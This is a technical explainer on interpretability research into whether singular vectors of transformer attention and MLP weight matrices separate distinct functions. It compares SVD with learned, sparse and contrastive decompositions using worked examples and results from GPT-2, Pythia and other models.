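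A rotated basis that leaves the matrix unchanged would avoid this problem. Suppose one singular direction contributes 10, and another contributes 0 because neither token has anything along it. Blending the two directions by 45 degrees gives two parts that contribute 5 each, so SVD would be the sparser division. If real heads passed this test over many prompts, the case for singular directions would be much stronger. (It matters that SVD uses only the weights. For any single pair of tokens, some division puts the entire score into one part, so a division fitted to the prompt would prove nothing.)

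### Large contributions from small singular values

In Pythia, the largest contributions to relative attention often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. The researchers reasonably take this as further evidence that a few dominant singular values don't cause the sparsity. But this result doesn't fit the toy model well, where the most important features took the largest singular values.

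One possible reason is that IOI uses only a minor part of what these heads do. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) give some indirect support for this in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*. When they removed the singular values too large to have come from a random matrix in Mistral-7B, a much larger model, scores on three general benchmarks fell almost to chance. Removing the same number of smaller values lowered scores less, but still noticeably. They decomposed the query, key, value and output matrices separately, so their directions aren't the ones in the Pythia experiment.

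*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats the top three singular vectors of each head's matrices as candidate features and generates descriptions of them automatically. This selection could easily leave out the directions a head uses for a task like IOI, because those directions may have small singular values.

### Is sparsity evidence of alignment?

Sparsity is expected when singular vectors align with features, but it can also arise without alignment. The earlier QK matrix $a_1b_1^\top + a_2b_2^\top$, with overlapping features, is an example. If the current token is $a_1$ and the other token is $b_1$, the first singular direction contributes 1.125 and the second 0.125. The first direction supplies 90% of the score, but it represents an average of two features. It would contribute the same share for $a_2$ and $b_2$, so a researcher who saw it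 active on both kinds of text might conclude that they share a feature.

Franco and Crovella (2024) argued that the features a head uses are probably only nearly perpendicular, so each would be a combination of a few singular vectors rather than a match for just one. A head could then recognise more features than it has dimensions. This arrangement would also produce sparse attention, but a label for a single singular vector would describe only part of a feature.

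*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* raises another possibility. GPT-2's features are spread unevenly, with many pointing in similar directions. Some singular vectors may follow those directions and so reflect what many features have in common.

The count of directions can also mislead, because large positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose a head has one contribution of 10, 31 of 5 each, and 32 of about −4.84 each. They add up to 10, so the count is 1, although the other 63 directions each contribute about half as much as the largest in magnitude. $S$ ignores signs, so cancellation doesn't affect it, and its value here is 0.98.

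A count of 1 to 4 out of 64 isn't remarkable in itself, because pure noise also gives low counts. If a head's 64 contributions were random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and their total was one standard deviation above zero, the four or five largest would usually be enough to reach that total.

The Pythia evidence is stronger than the count alone because $S$ also fell over training, but it comes from one prompt. The GPT-2 evidence covers many more prompts, but it consists only of counts and has no rotated control.

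The descriptions that Franco and colleagues generated for their traced signals provide some indirect evidence that singular directions are meaningful. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished text with a strong signal from random text with a median accuracy of 0.70 in GPT-2 small, 0.65 in Pythia-160M and 0.60 in Gemma-2 2B. They cite 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features, whose training encourages them to be separable. They call the descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive, and a direction that blends two related features could still have a usable description.

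A more direct test would compare singular vectors with features found by another method. The GPT-2 autoencoders that the researchers used to measure unevenness would provide thousands of candidate features. Every singular vector would match at least one of so many candidates a little by chance, so the test would have to show that singular vectors match better than randomly rotated ones do. Autoencoder features are only estimates too, but two such different methods would be unlikely to agree if neither had found anything real.

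## When do singular vectors fail to separate functions?

SVD recovered the name job and the bracket job in the earlier toy head because the two jobs used perpendicular directions, differed in strength and took up one direction each. A trained head may not meet these conditions, and its singular vectors look equally tidy either way, since SVD always gives perpendicular vectors in order of strength. (The input matrix of an MLP layer has a further problem, because the nonlinear function makes its directions interact.)

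### Functions that overlap

SVD can blend overlapping features in an OV matrix, as it did in the earlier QK matrix $a_1b_1^\top + a_2b_2^\top$. For example, an OV matrix might have two equally strong functions whose reading directions $a_1$ and $a_2$ are 60° apart and whose writing directions $b_1$ and $b_2$ are also 60° apart. The stronger singular direction's input vector then has a cosine similarity of 0.87 to both $a_1$ and $a_2$, while the weaker one's input vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to $a_1$ and −0.5 to $a_2$.

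Someone labelling these directions would probably describe one broad function and one contrast, because the stronger direction responds equally to both kinds of input and only the sign of the weaker one distinguishes them. If a mask removed the weaker direction, the head would write the same thing for $a_1$ and $a_2$, and no choice of mask values could keep one function and remove the other.

Overlap on one side is enough to cause trouble on both. If the reading directions have cosine similarity $c$ and the writing directions have cosine similarity $d$, two equally strong functions give the singular values

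$$\sqrt{(1+c)(1+d)} \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{(1-c)(1-d)}$$

When the reading directions are 60° apart and the writing directions are perpendicular, the singular values are 1.22 and 0.71. Each output singular vector is then 45° from both $b_1$ and $b_2$, even though the head's two outputs don't overlap.

A difference in strength helps singular vectors recover the stronger function accurately, but not the weaker one. If one function is three times as strong as the other and both angles are still 60°, the top input vector has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the stronger function's reading direction, while the second input vector has a similarity of only 0.77 to the weaker function's. A larger difference in strength can't raise the second similarity above 0.87, because the second vector has to be perpendicular to the first.

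It is unclear how common such overlaps are in language models. In the toy model of *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, the features that the head used became perpendicular during training. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.04. Unrelated functions, such as copying names and closing brackets, may therefore separate well enough. Related functions, such as promoting "she" and promoting "her", seem more likely to overlap.

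### Singular values that are nearly equal

SVD can also blend perpendicular functions if they are equally strong. If both jobs in the toy head had a strength of 3, the head's matrix would be

$$3\,u_1v_1^\top + 3\,u_2v_2^\top = \tfrac{3}{2}(u_1+u_2)(v_1+v_2)^\top + \tfrac{3}{2}(u_1-u_2)(v_1-v_2)^\top$$

Both sides are valid singular value decompositions. The left side separates the functions and the right side mixes them equally, but the matrix provides no basis for choosing between them. SVD determines only the plane that the two directions span.

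When two singular values are close but not equal, the directions are well defined but fragile. Suppose a small change to the matrix makes $u_1$ also write an amount $e$ along $v_2$, and $u_2$ write the same amount along $v_1$. The pair of directions then turns by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2e}{\sigma_1 - \sigma_2}$$

Neighboring singular values of GPT-2's OV matrices are fairly close together. In the plot for GPT-2 medium, the 64 values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, so if they started near 10, each was about 4% smaller than the one before. In Ahmad and colleagues' pronoun results for GPT-2 small, the two strongest directions have singular values of 9.23 and 8.87 in head 9.7, a gap of 4%, and 9.15 and 7.87 in head 10.9, a gap of 14%. In head 11.8, the values fall from 6.52 to 4.32 over 17 steps, about 2.4% per step.

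The gap in head 9.7 is so small that a change of $e = 0.18$, about 2% of either singular value, would turn the two directions by 22.5°. The same change would turn the top pair in head 10.9 by only 8°. However, the two directions in head 9.7 have different word lists, one with "their" and "they" and the other with "his" and "himself". A thorough blend would probably have mixed the lists, so the labels may be right despite the small gap, but slightly more training or a different treatment of the biases could change them.

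The toy experiments on alignment avoided this problem because, whenever the head had several pairs of features to detect, the researchers gave each pair a different target score, such as 24, 21, 18 and 15. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when two functions are equally important to a model.

### Dependence on scale

In a transformer without normalisation, one could double a coordinate of the residual stream wherever components write it and halve the weights wherever they read it. The model would compute the same thing, but its matrices would have different singular vectors. Rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it, doesn't cause this problem, because the singular vectors rotate with the stream and the singular values stay the same.

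This exact change isn't possible in GPT-2, because its normalisation step depends on the size of all the coordinates together. That step subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. But the gains introduce another arbitrary choice, because researchers can either treat them as part of the normalisation or fold them into the weight matrix that follows. This choice doesn't affect the model's output, but it usually changes the matrix's SVD.

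For example, the toy head reads names along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and brackets along $(0.8, -0.6)$, and SVD separates the two jobs perfectly before the gains are folded in. Folding in gains of 2 and 1 changes these vectors to $(1.2, 0.8)$ and $(1.6, -0.6)$, which are only 54° apart. The strongest direction then writes 0.25 units of "predict a closing bracket" for every 0.97 units of "predict Mary".

Subtracting the mean makes the coordinates add up to zero, so once the gains are folded in, we can also add the same number to every entry in a column of the weight matrix without affecting the model. This can still change the singular vectors.

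One remedy is to measure size by how much the inputs actually vary. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the vectors that an OV matrix $M$ receives on ordinary text. Instead of $M$ alone, one decomposes

$$C^{1/2} M = \sum_k s_k \, p_k v_k^\top$$

where $C^{1/2}$ is the matrix whose square is $C$. Each $s_k$ is then the standard deviation of the amount that the head writes along $v_k$, and the amounts for different directions are uncorrelated. Stretching the input changes $C$ and $M$ in ways that cancel, so $s_k$ and $v_k$ stay the same. For a QK matrix, which reads from the stream on both sides, one multiplies by a covariance matrix on both sides.

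The alignment theorem gives some support for this. Under the theorem, the feature covariance distorts the singular vectors of a head that has one pair of features to detect, and the weighted decomposition can undo that distortion. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* shows that the token covariance is a multiple of the feature covariance when features occur independently and equally often, as the theorem assumes. Features in real text often occur together, so the correction would be less exact.

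Weighting also has drawbacks. The directions depend on the text used to estimate $C$, whereas ordinary SVD needs only the weights. A function that matters only on rare inputs may get a very small $s_k$. For an OV matrix, the weighting corrects only the input side, so the result still depends on the scale of the output. Functions that often occur together can still blend, because the method produces uncorrelated directions.

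### More features than directions

A QK matrix in GPT-2 small has only 64 singular directions, so it can't give every pair of features its own direction if the head uses more than 64 pairs. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* tests this with two small heads. One had 5 dimensions and had to detect 5 to 10 pairs, and the other had 10 dimensions and had to detect 10 to 20. The target scores fell steadily from one pair to the next.

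Most directions still matched one pair each, while the least important pairs mostly shared the direction with the smallest singular value. For example, if four of the five directions in the smaller head matched one pair each, the remaining six pairs had to share the fifth.

A head can't distinguish pairs that share a direction. Suppose it should attend when $a_5$ is paired with $b_5$ and when $a_6$ is paired with $b_6$, and both pairs use the same direction. Then $a_5$ also raises the score of a token with $b_6$, which it shouldn't.

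If real heads behave like the toy heads, several features are more likely to share a direction with a small singular value than one with a large singular value. In Pythia-160M, the largest contributions to attention on an IOI prompt often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. If several features do share these directions, a label based only on IOI prompts would miss the features that those prompts don't involve.

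The researchers describe this experiment as preliminary. They tested only up to twice the head's capacity, while a head in a language model might use many times more features than it has dimensions. The target scores also fell steadily, which made some pairs clearly less important than others. If many pairs were equally important, there would be no obvious group to put on the last direction.

### Functions spread over several heads

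Decomposing one head can't recover a function that exists only in the combined output of several heads. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan studied this problem, called attention-head superposition, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than they would by chance. In a skip-trigram, an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one.

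Patterns that share the same earlier token are difficult to separate. Suppose "Paris" appears earlier in the text, and the model should predict "France" after "in" but "French" after "speaks". One head could attend to "Paris" from both words, but its OV matrix reads only the attended token. The head would therefore write the same vector both times and raise the logits of both answers.

When there were more of these incompatible patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. A made-up example shows how this can work. Suppose the model also has to predict "Louvre" after "visits". It has two heads, which write these amounts when they attend to "Paris":

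| | "France" | "French" | "Louvre" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Head B | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A model might predict "France" when only head A attends to "Paris" from "in", "French" when only head B attends to it from "speaks", and "Louvre" when both attend to it from "visits". Neither head performs the "Louvre" function alone. SVD of head A would give one direction that reads "Paris" and writes a mixture of all three words, and splitting head A's matrix another way wouldn't reveal what the mixture is for.

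Jermyn, Olah and Henighan asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, and Anthropic corrected part of the work in July 2023. The models needed fewer heads than the original note suggested, since one head that copies tokens and another that does the opposite can solve the task perfectly. This solution still uses two heads, so the difficulty for SVD remains.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes another form of the problem. In its toy task, the current token is always the same, but the right output depends on several earlier tokens, including some that a given head doesn't attend to. A two-head model solved the task with perfect accuracy, and its heads seemed to use attention as a series of if-else rules. For example, if a head attends to B only when A is missing, then what it writes after attending to B can also depend on A's absence. The OV matrix alone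 wouldn't show this condition.

*Gated Attention Blocks* reports some success in undoing the mixing. Its method trains a modified attention block to copy the original block's behaviour, with a penalty for using many heads at once. On several toy datasets of incompatible skip-trigrams, each pattern ended up in one modified head. The method replaces the original heads with new ones, so it doesn't directly explain the original heads' weights.

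Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Attention* that Anthropic made attention superposition a research priority partly because of a toy model. Evidence from trained language models is less direct, but the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has a mild version of attention superposition. Four S-inhibition heads help to send the position signal, and removing the main direction from any one of them weakened the name-mover's preference only slightly. SVD finds useful directions in these heads, but it doesn't show that the directions belong to one function. Researchers learned that by comparing the heads.

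### Small singular values can matter

A direction with a large singular value can be irrelevant to a task, as the strongest OV direction in head 11.7 was. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) looked for the opposite case, important directions with small singular values, in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-8B.

They compared each weight matrix with a random one. If a large matrix has independent random entries, its singular values fall within a range predicted by the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide, such as an MLP matrix in BERT or Pythia, the top of this range is three times the bottom. For a square matrix, the range extends down to zero, so no value can fall below it. Values outside the range suggest that training has changed the matrix.

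In most cases, the query, key and value matrices had unusually large singular values. Some MLP matrices, and Llama's key and value matrices, also had unusually small ones. To see whether these were meaningful, the researchers compared the singular vectors with the main directions in which each layer's inputs vary. In BERT's tenth block, the vectors with the largest and smallest singular values in the first MLP matrix often had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with one of those directions. For a random vector, the best match would be about 0.12. In Pythia, the vectors with large singular values began to match after only 1,000 training steps, and those with small values much later.

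In the removal tests, the researchers divided the singular values into ten equal groups by size. For one type of matrix at a time, they set one group to zero throughout Pythia and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing the largest values raised perplexity the most. In the query, key and value matrices, the increase got smaller as the removed values got smaller. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing groups from the middle.

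Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. According to the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential group after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether removing small singular values is harmful. However, in *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a small personal project on DistilBERT, the small values mattered most early in fine-tuning and less after longer training.

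The inputs along these small directions may simply be large. If so, weighting by the activation covariance would move the directions up the order.

These results apply less directly to attention heads than to MLP layers, because Staats and colleagues decomposed the query, key, value and output matrices of whole layers, not the QK and OV products of single heads. In Pythia's query, key and value matrices, small singular values contributed, but less than large ones. In Llama's key and value matrices, the directions with unusually small values matched the main input directions, but the removal tests didn't include Llama. Removing a tenth of the directions also doesn't show whether any one of them has a separate function.

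A matrix that looks random can still be useful. In an appendix, the researchers trained two small image classifiers, one of them set up to keep its weights close to their random starting values. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values clearly reduced that network's accuracy but had almost no effect on the ordinary one. Later layers can depend on details of a random matrix even if training barely changed it.

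### Checking a head before trusting its directions

A researcher can start by looking for neighbouring singular values that differ by only a few percent, then add a little random noise to the matrix and repeat the SVD. If the corresponding vectors rotate a lot, the researcher should label those directions as a group. For Pythia, comparing two checkpoints from late in training would test the same thing using weight changes from training instead of random noise.

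The decomposition is also worth repeating with and without the normalisation gains folded in, and again with covariance weighting. If a label holds under only one of these choices, it depends on that choice as much as on the head.

To look for blended functions, one can plot how strongly tokens from a wide range of text activate two directions. If each direction has its own function, most strongly active tokens should lie near one axis or the other. In the 60° example, tokens with $a_1$ or $a_2$ would instead form two lines, 30° above and below the stronger direction's axis. Such angled lines suggest that the functions lie between the singular directions. If one line contains several unrelated kinds of text, the direction may hold several features. Prompts from a single task can't show either pattern reliably.

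Comparison with a random matrix can show whether training shaped a direction, but only if the random matrix is a suitable baseline. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* uses the product of two random matrices, since a QK matrix is itself a product. The post treats any departure from that baseline as learned structure, but weight decay also changes singular values. Dewage and colleagues warn that their cutoff is approximate, because trained weights aren't random Gaussian and may include more extreme values. Even a singular value outside the random range doesn't show that its direction has only one function.

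Finally, a researcher can check whether other heads attend to the same token and write along similar or opposing vectors. If so, the researcher can change the direction in one head and then in all of them together, recomputing the later layers each time. If the expected effect appears only when several heads change, the label applies to the group of heads.

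## Do other decompositions separate functions better?

SVD's parts must be perpendicular to each other, can't outnumber the matrix's rank and, in attention, each belong to a single head. Other methods drop one or more of these restrictions, but they need text, training or prompts written for a particular feature, and some only approximate the original weights.

### Training parts that the model can do without

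*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) describes Goodfire's method, adversarial parameter decomposition, which learns the parts instead of calculating them. Each part is still a rank-1 matrix, but the parts don't have to be perpendicular, and a matrix can have more parts than rows or columns. In the earlier example of superposition, three features shared two dimensions. SVD can return only two parts for a matrix that reads those features, while this method can return three. The parts and a remainder term add up exactly to the original matrix, and training keeps the remainder small.

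A second network looks at the model's internal vectors and gives each part a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. The training then replaces the original matrix with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c \, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

and penalises any change in the model's predictions. If a part has an importance of 0, its mask $m_c$ can take any value, so the model has to work with that part present, absent or weakened. If the importance is 1, the part stays. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage parts that matter on many different tokens.

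The importances depend on context, unlike Ahmad and colleagues' mask values, which are fixed for a whole task. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which adapts an earlier version of the method, gives a reason for this. If a sentence contains "bank" twice, the later one probably matters more for the output, but a network that processes one token at a time might have to give both the same importance. The paper therefore adds a small attention network that compares tokens.

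Unlike Ahmad and colleagues' masks, Goodfire's method also requires that the unimportant parts be removable in any combination. Suppose one part adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so an ordinary mask could drop them and make the circuit look simpler than it is. Goodfire's method has to count both as important, because removing only one would change the prediction. Since nobody can test every combination, the training tries random ones and uses gradient ascent to search for the one that changes the prediction most.

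Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. They allowed up to 38,912 parts across the 24 weight matrices, but only about 10,000 were ever used, and an average token needed 205. SVD of the same matrices would give up to 18,432 directions, so the decomposition didn't use more parts than SVD overall, even though it was allowed to.

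### One head, two behaviours, several heads

The method splits the query matrix of a whole layer, so one part can act in several heads. Let query part $c$ read $a_c$ and write $p_c^h$ in head $h$, and let key part $d$ read $b_d$ and write $r_d^h$. Leaving out the effect of position, the head's QK matrix is

$$W_{QK}^{h} = \sum_{c,d} \left(p_c^h \cdot r_d^h\right) a_c b_d^\top$$

Any query part can therefore work with any key part, whereas SVD pairs each $u_k$ with exactly one $v_k$.

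In layer 1, one query part and one key part are important on almost every token. Together they draw attention to the most recent tokens, especially in head 1.1. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query parts changed attention very little. The same query part also combines with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks to draw attention to the latest boundary in the text.

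Head 1.1 thus takes part in two behaviours, each of which extends over several heads. SVD of a single head can't recover this kind of arrangement. Because the query part belongs to both behaviours, the unit with a recognisable function is a pair of parts.

In a narrower example, a query part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It pairs with one key part that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there", so the two pairs detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". They work mostly in head 1.3 and less in 1.5. The separation is imperfect. Both pairs respond to "it is", and a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

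Splitting the query and key matrices separately would be a problem for SVD, because many pairs of matrices produce the same attention. It matters less here because the training scores each part by the effect of removing it, and that effect is the same whichever equivalent pair the model stores.

### How faithful are the learned parts?

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss on held-out text under several kinds of removal. To show how high each loss was, they found the point in training when the original model had the same loss.

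| What the decomposed model keeps (without the remainder) | Loss | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with the others randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the important parts therefore gives a model no better than the original was after about a tenth of its training. Removing certain combinations of the unimportant parts also changes the model's predictions greatly. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, when the predictions no longer resembled the original's.

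Complete resistance may be unrealistic, since a search can add up small amounts of noise from many unused parts. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much resistance is enough.

Their most useful result for judging SVD masks comes from a pronoun prompt. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When the researchers searched for the parts needed for this prediction without testing damaging combinations, they found six, which together raised the probability to 0.895. These formed two readable paths, one carrying femaleness from "princess" and one detecting the verb. But when an adversary chose which of the other parts to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, and the probability under attack was 0.443.

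So the six parts are enough to produce "her", but many others affect whether the model produces it. No one has tested Ahmad and colleagues' masks this way. Their pruned directions might include many that matter individually but whose effects cancel when all of them are masked at once.

Bushnaq and colleagues also directly edited a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon. They made it write the direction for "o", which turned the model's emoticons into surprised faces. An ordinary fine-tuning method with 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers chose this example because it looked easy, so it shows that editing a learned part can change a model's behavior as intended, but not how often this works.

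### Parts with few connections

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for parts that touch few coordinates. They approximate a matrix as $W \approx AB$, where both factors consist mostly of zeros. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a rank-1 part. The factors minimise the average error on vectors $h$ that the matrix receives on ordinary text,

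$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$$

subject to a limit on the number of non-zero entries. The solver adjusts one factor at a time and discards the smallest entries. A variant uses no text and compares $AB$ with $W$ directly.

A small example shows why sparsity can help. Suppose one function reads neurons 1 and 2 and writes to the first output coordinate, and another reads neurons 2 and 3 and writes to the second:

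$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

These parts have six non-zero entries in total, while the two parts SVD gives have nine. One SVD part reads along (1, 2, 1) and writes along (1, 1), and the other reads along (1, 0, −1) and writes along (1, −1). Choosing the decomposition with fewer non-zero entries separates the two functions that SVD mixes.

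However, the preference depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the output by 45 degrees, the two original parts have eight non-zero entries and the blended SVD parts have only seven. The neurons of an MLP layer are a natural choice of coordinates because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such natural coordinates, and every matrix in a transformer block reads from it or writes to it.

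Yan and colleagues first replaced the output matrix of MLP layer 8 in GPT-2 small. For each task, they ranked the parts by an estimate of their contribution to the gap between right and wrong answers. They then kept the top parts, set the rest to their average activation, and measured how much of the gap remained. They also ran the reverse test, setting the top parts to their average activation and keeping the rest. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, gendered pronouns and completing Python documentation.

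The replacement used 16,384 tokens of text and raised the model's loss by only 0.0009, while the transcoders in the comparison trained on about two million tokens to reach a similar loss. On all four tasks, the sparse parts matched the transcoders' circuit results with far fewer connections (non-zero entries in the chosen parts). In a version of the test that set unwanted parts to zero, a sparser factorization needed 12,303 connections to preserve the whole greater-than gap, and a transcoder needed 184,320.

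Most of that difference comes from the size of each part. Every transcoder feature here has 3,840 connections, so 184,320 connections are 48 features. The sparse parts average 768 connections, so 12,303 connections are about 16 parts. The number of parts falls by a factor of three and the size of each by a factor of five. (The sparser factorization also raised the loss more, by 0.0083, so this pair isn't evenly matched.)

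Yan and colleagues also claim an advantage over Goodfire's method, but that comparison is weak. Goodfire's original objective never reached a low enough loss in this setting, so they used a variant that reconstructs the matrix's output and lacks the adversary that makes Goodfire's parts removable in any combination.

### The direct comparison with SVD

Yan and colleagues also split the same GPT-2 matrix by exact SVD, as Xue and Andrzejak do for their detector-effector units, and by ten random bases. For a random rotation $Q$ they wrote

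$$W = (WQ^\top)\,Q$$

and treated each column of $WQ^\top$ with its row of $Q$ as a part. This is the rotated basis that the mask experiments on attention heads lacked, applied here to an MLP matrix.

Both SVD and the random bases needed more connections than the sparse parts to reach the same results, which was almost inevitable. An SVD part of this matrix has 3,840 connections, while the sparse parts in the main comparison average 1,536, so SVD would use 2.5 times as many connections even if it needed the same number of parts.

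Counting parts is a fairer comparison and gives a less one-sided result. SVD and the random bases were competitive on IOI and on the easier levels of the reverse test for Python documentation, while the sparse parts did better in most other cases. This suggests that sparsity concentrates a task in fewer parts, at least in one MLP layer, but it doesn't show that the parts are separate functions.

Yan and colleagues don't say whether singular directions did better than random ones, though their experiment could also have shown this. They wanted to isolate the effect of sparsity, so they discuss SVD and the random bases together.

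### Larger models and models trained to be sparse

Yan and colleagues used only 2,048 tokens to replace one MLP matrix in a large model, Qwen3.5-27B, and again needed fewer connections than with trained replacements. Replacing a whole model is harder because errors build up. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after fine-tuning the non-zero entries on 16 million tokens.

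A model trained from the start with the same number of non-zero weights reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. Such models take a lot of compute, but their weights are easier to explain. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* used a language model to write a short account of when each weight matters, then checked each account on new text. The accounts passed for 17–35% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two ordinary ones. Training a sparse model doesn't explain an existing one, though, because the two may have learned to do the same tasks differently.

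The evidence on attention heads is limited. Yan and colleagues show that removing one query part from head 9.3 of GPT-2 small shifts most of the head's attention to the first token, but they found this part by searching for strongly interacting ones. They also warn that the parts depend on the text, the starting point and the sparsity limit. SVD avoids these choices because it depends only on the matrix.

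### Comparing queries and keys with and without a feature

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature they already want to find. They collect pairs of query and key vectors in which the feature matches, and pairs in which it doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. For each group they average the product of every query coordinate with every key coordinate, and then subtract:

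$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

Suppose the first coordinate carries a category as 1 or −1, and the second carries something unrelated whose products average 0.4 in both groups. Then

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and only the category remains. SVD of $\Delta C$ gives the directions that carry the feature in the queries and in the keys. Lee and colleagues keep as many directions as they need to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size, so a feature can take up several dimensions. The directions for one feature are perpendicular to one another, but those for two different features can overlap.

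A test of the method used small attention heads trained to find an item by two hidden properties. When the head had enough dimensions for both properties, the method recovered the number of dimensions each one used. In that case, swapping the coordinates for both properties between two items moved all the attention from one item to the other. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head mixed them and the method no longer recovered the right numbers.

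Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Their main Llama experiment used heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) corresponded to one direction. Swapping an item's coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional space shifted much more attention to an item from another category than a swap in a random five-dimensional space. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use other features.

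The other experiment is more relevant to whether one head has several functions. Each prompt listed nine objects in nine labelled boxes and included a question about which box held one of them. A head could find the right label by the object's place in the list or by its identity. Place usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either set of coordinates moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping coordinates in random spaces of the same size had almost no effect.

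This is good evidence that two signals can enter one head through at least partly different directions, which the tracing experiments on head 9.9 couldn't establish. It is less clear that the signals serve separate functions, since both help to find the same box. The result also suggests that a single singular direction is often too small to capture a whole function. If a head uses nine dimensions to recognise an object's identity, SVD has to spread that function over at least nine directions.

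The main drawback is that researchers must know which feature to look for, so the method can't list everything a head does. It also measures vectors on chosen prompts instead of splitting the weights. Random spaces are an easy baseline to beat. Lee and colleagues note that the place signal appears in the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most. Those directions would have been a tougher comparison, as would the head's own singular directions.

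### Replacing a head's output or the head itself

The sparse autoencoder that Kissane and colleagues used on GPT-2 small decomposes an attention layer's output rather than its weights. Its features can overlap and can outnumber the dimensions, and one feature can combine the outputs of several heads. But the features describe only the layer's output, so they don't explain why a head attended to one token and not another.

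Low-rank sparse attention, a method from 2025, replaces the heads as well. It trains a much larger set of small heads to reproduce the layer's output. Each small head writes along a single direction, and only a few are active at each token. The attention patterns are those of the new heads, so researchers still have to show that the original heads compute the result the same way.

Both methods leave a reconstruction error, which can be large in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. When its output replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4, the loss rose to the level GPT-4 had reached after 10% of its training. Their own decomposition covers every layer and, with parts removed, scores between 8% and 27% on the same measure. The models differ so much in size that this comparison is only a rough guide.

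Bushnaq and colleagues made a closer comparison with transcoders in their own model. When each method was trained in its usual way, the parts from their weight decomposition gave a lower loss for the same number of active units, but they had no clear advantage when both methods were trained for the same objective. The weight decomposition was less prone to splitting, however. A transcoder given more features split broad features into narrower ones, while the weight decomposition used almost the same number of parts even when offered up to four times as many. The comparison covered only MLP layers, so it doesn't show how the parts compare with autoencoders on attention.

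### The methods side by side

| Method | Perpendicular parts? | Data for the split | Training cost | Match with the original weights | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | Yes | None | None | Exact | Gemma-2 2B, for tracing signals |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | No | Large text sample | High: trains the parts and an importance network | Exact with the remainder term | 67 million parameters, whole model |
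| Sparse weight decomposition | No | None, or a few thousand tokens for one matrix | Low for one matrix; a whole model needs fine-tuning | Approximate | Qwen3.5-27B, one matrix |
| Contrastive covariances | Only within one feature | Paired prompts for each feature | None | Doesn't split the weights | Llama 3.1-8B, selected heads |
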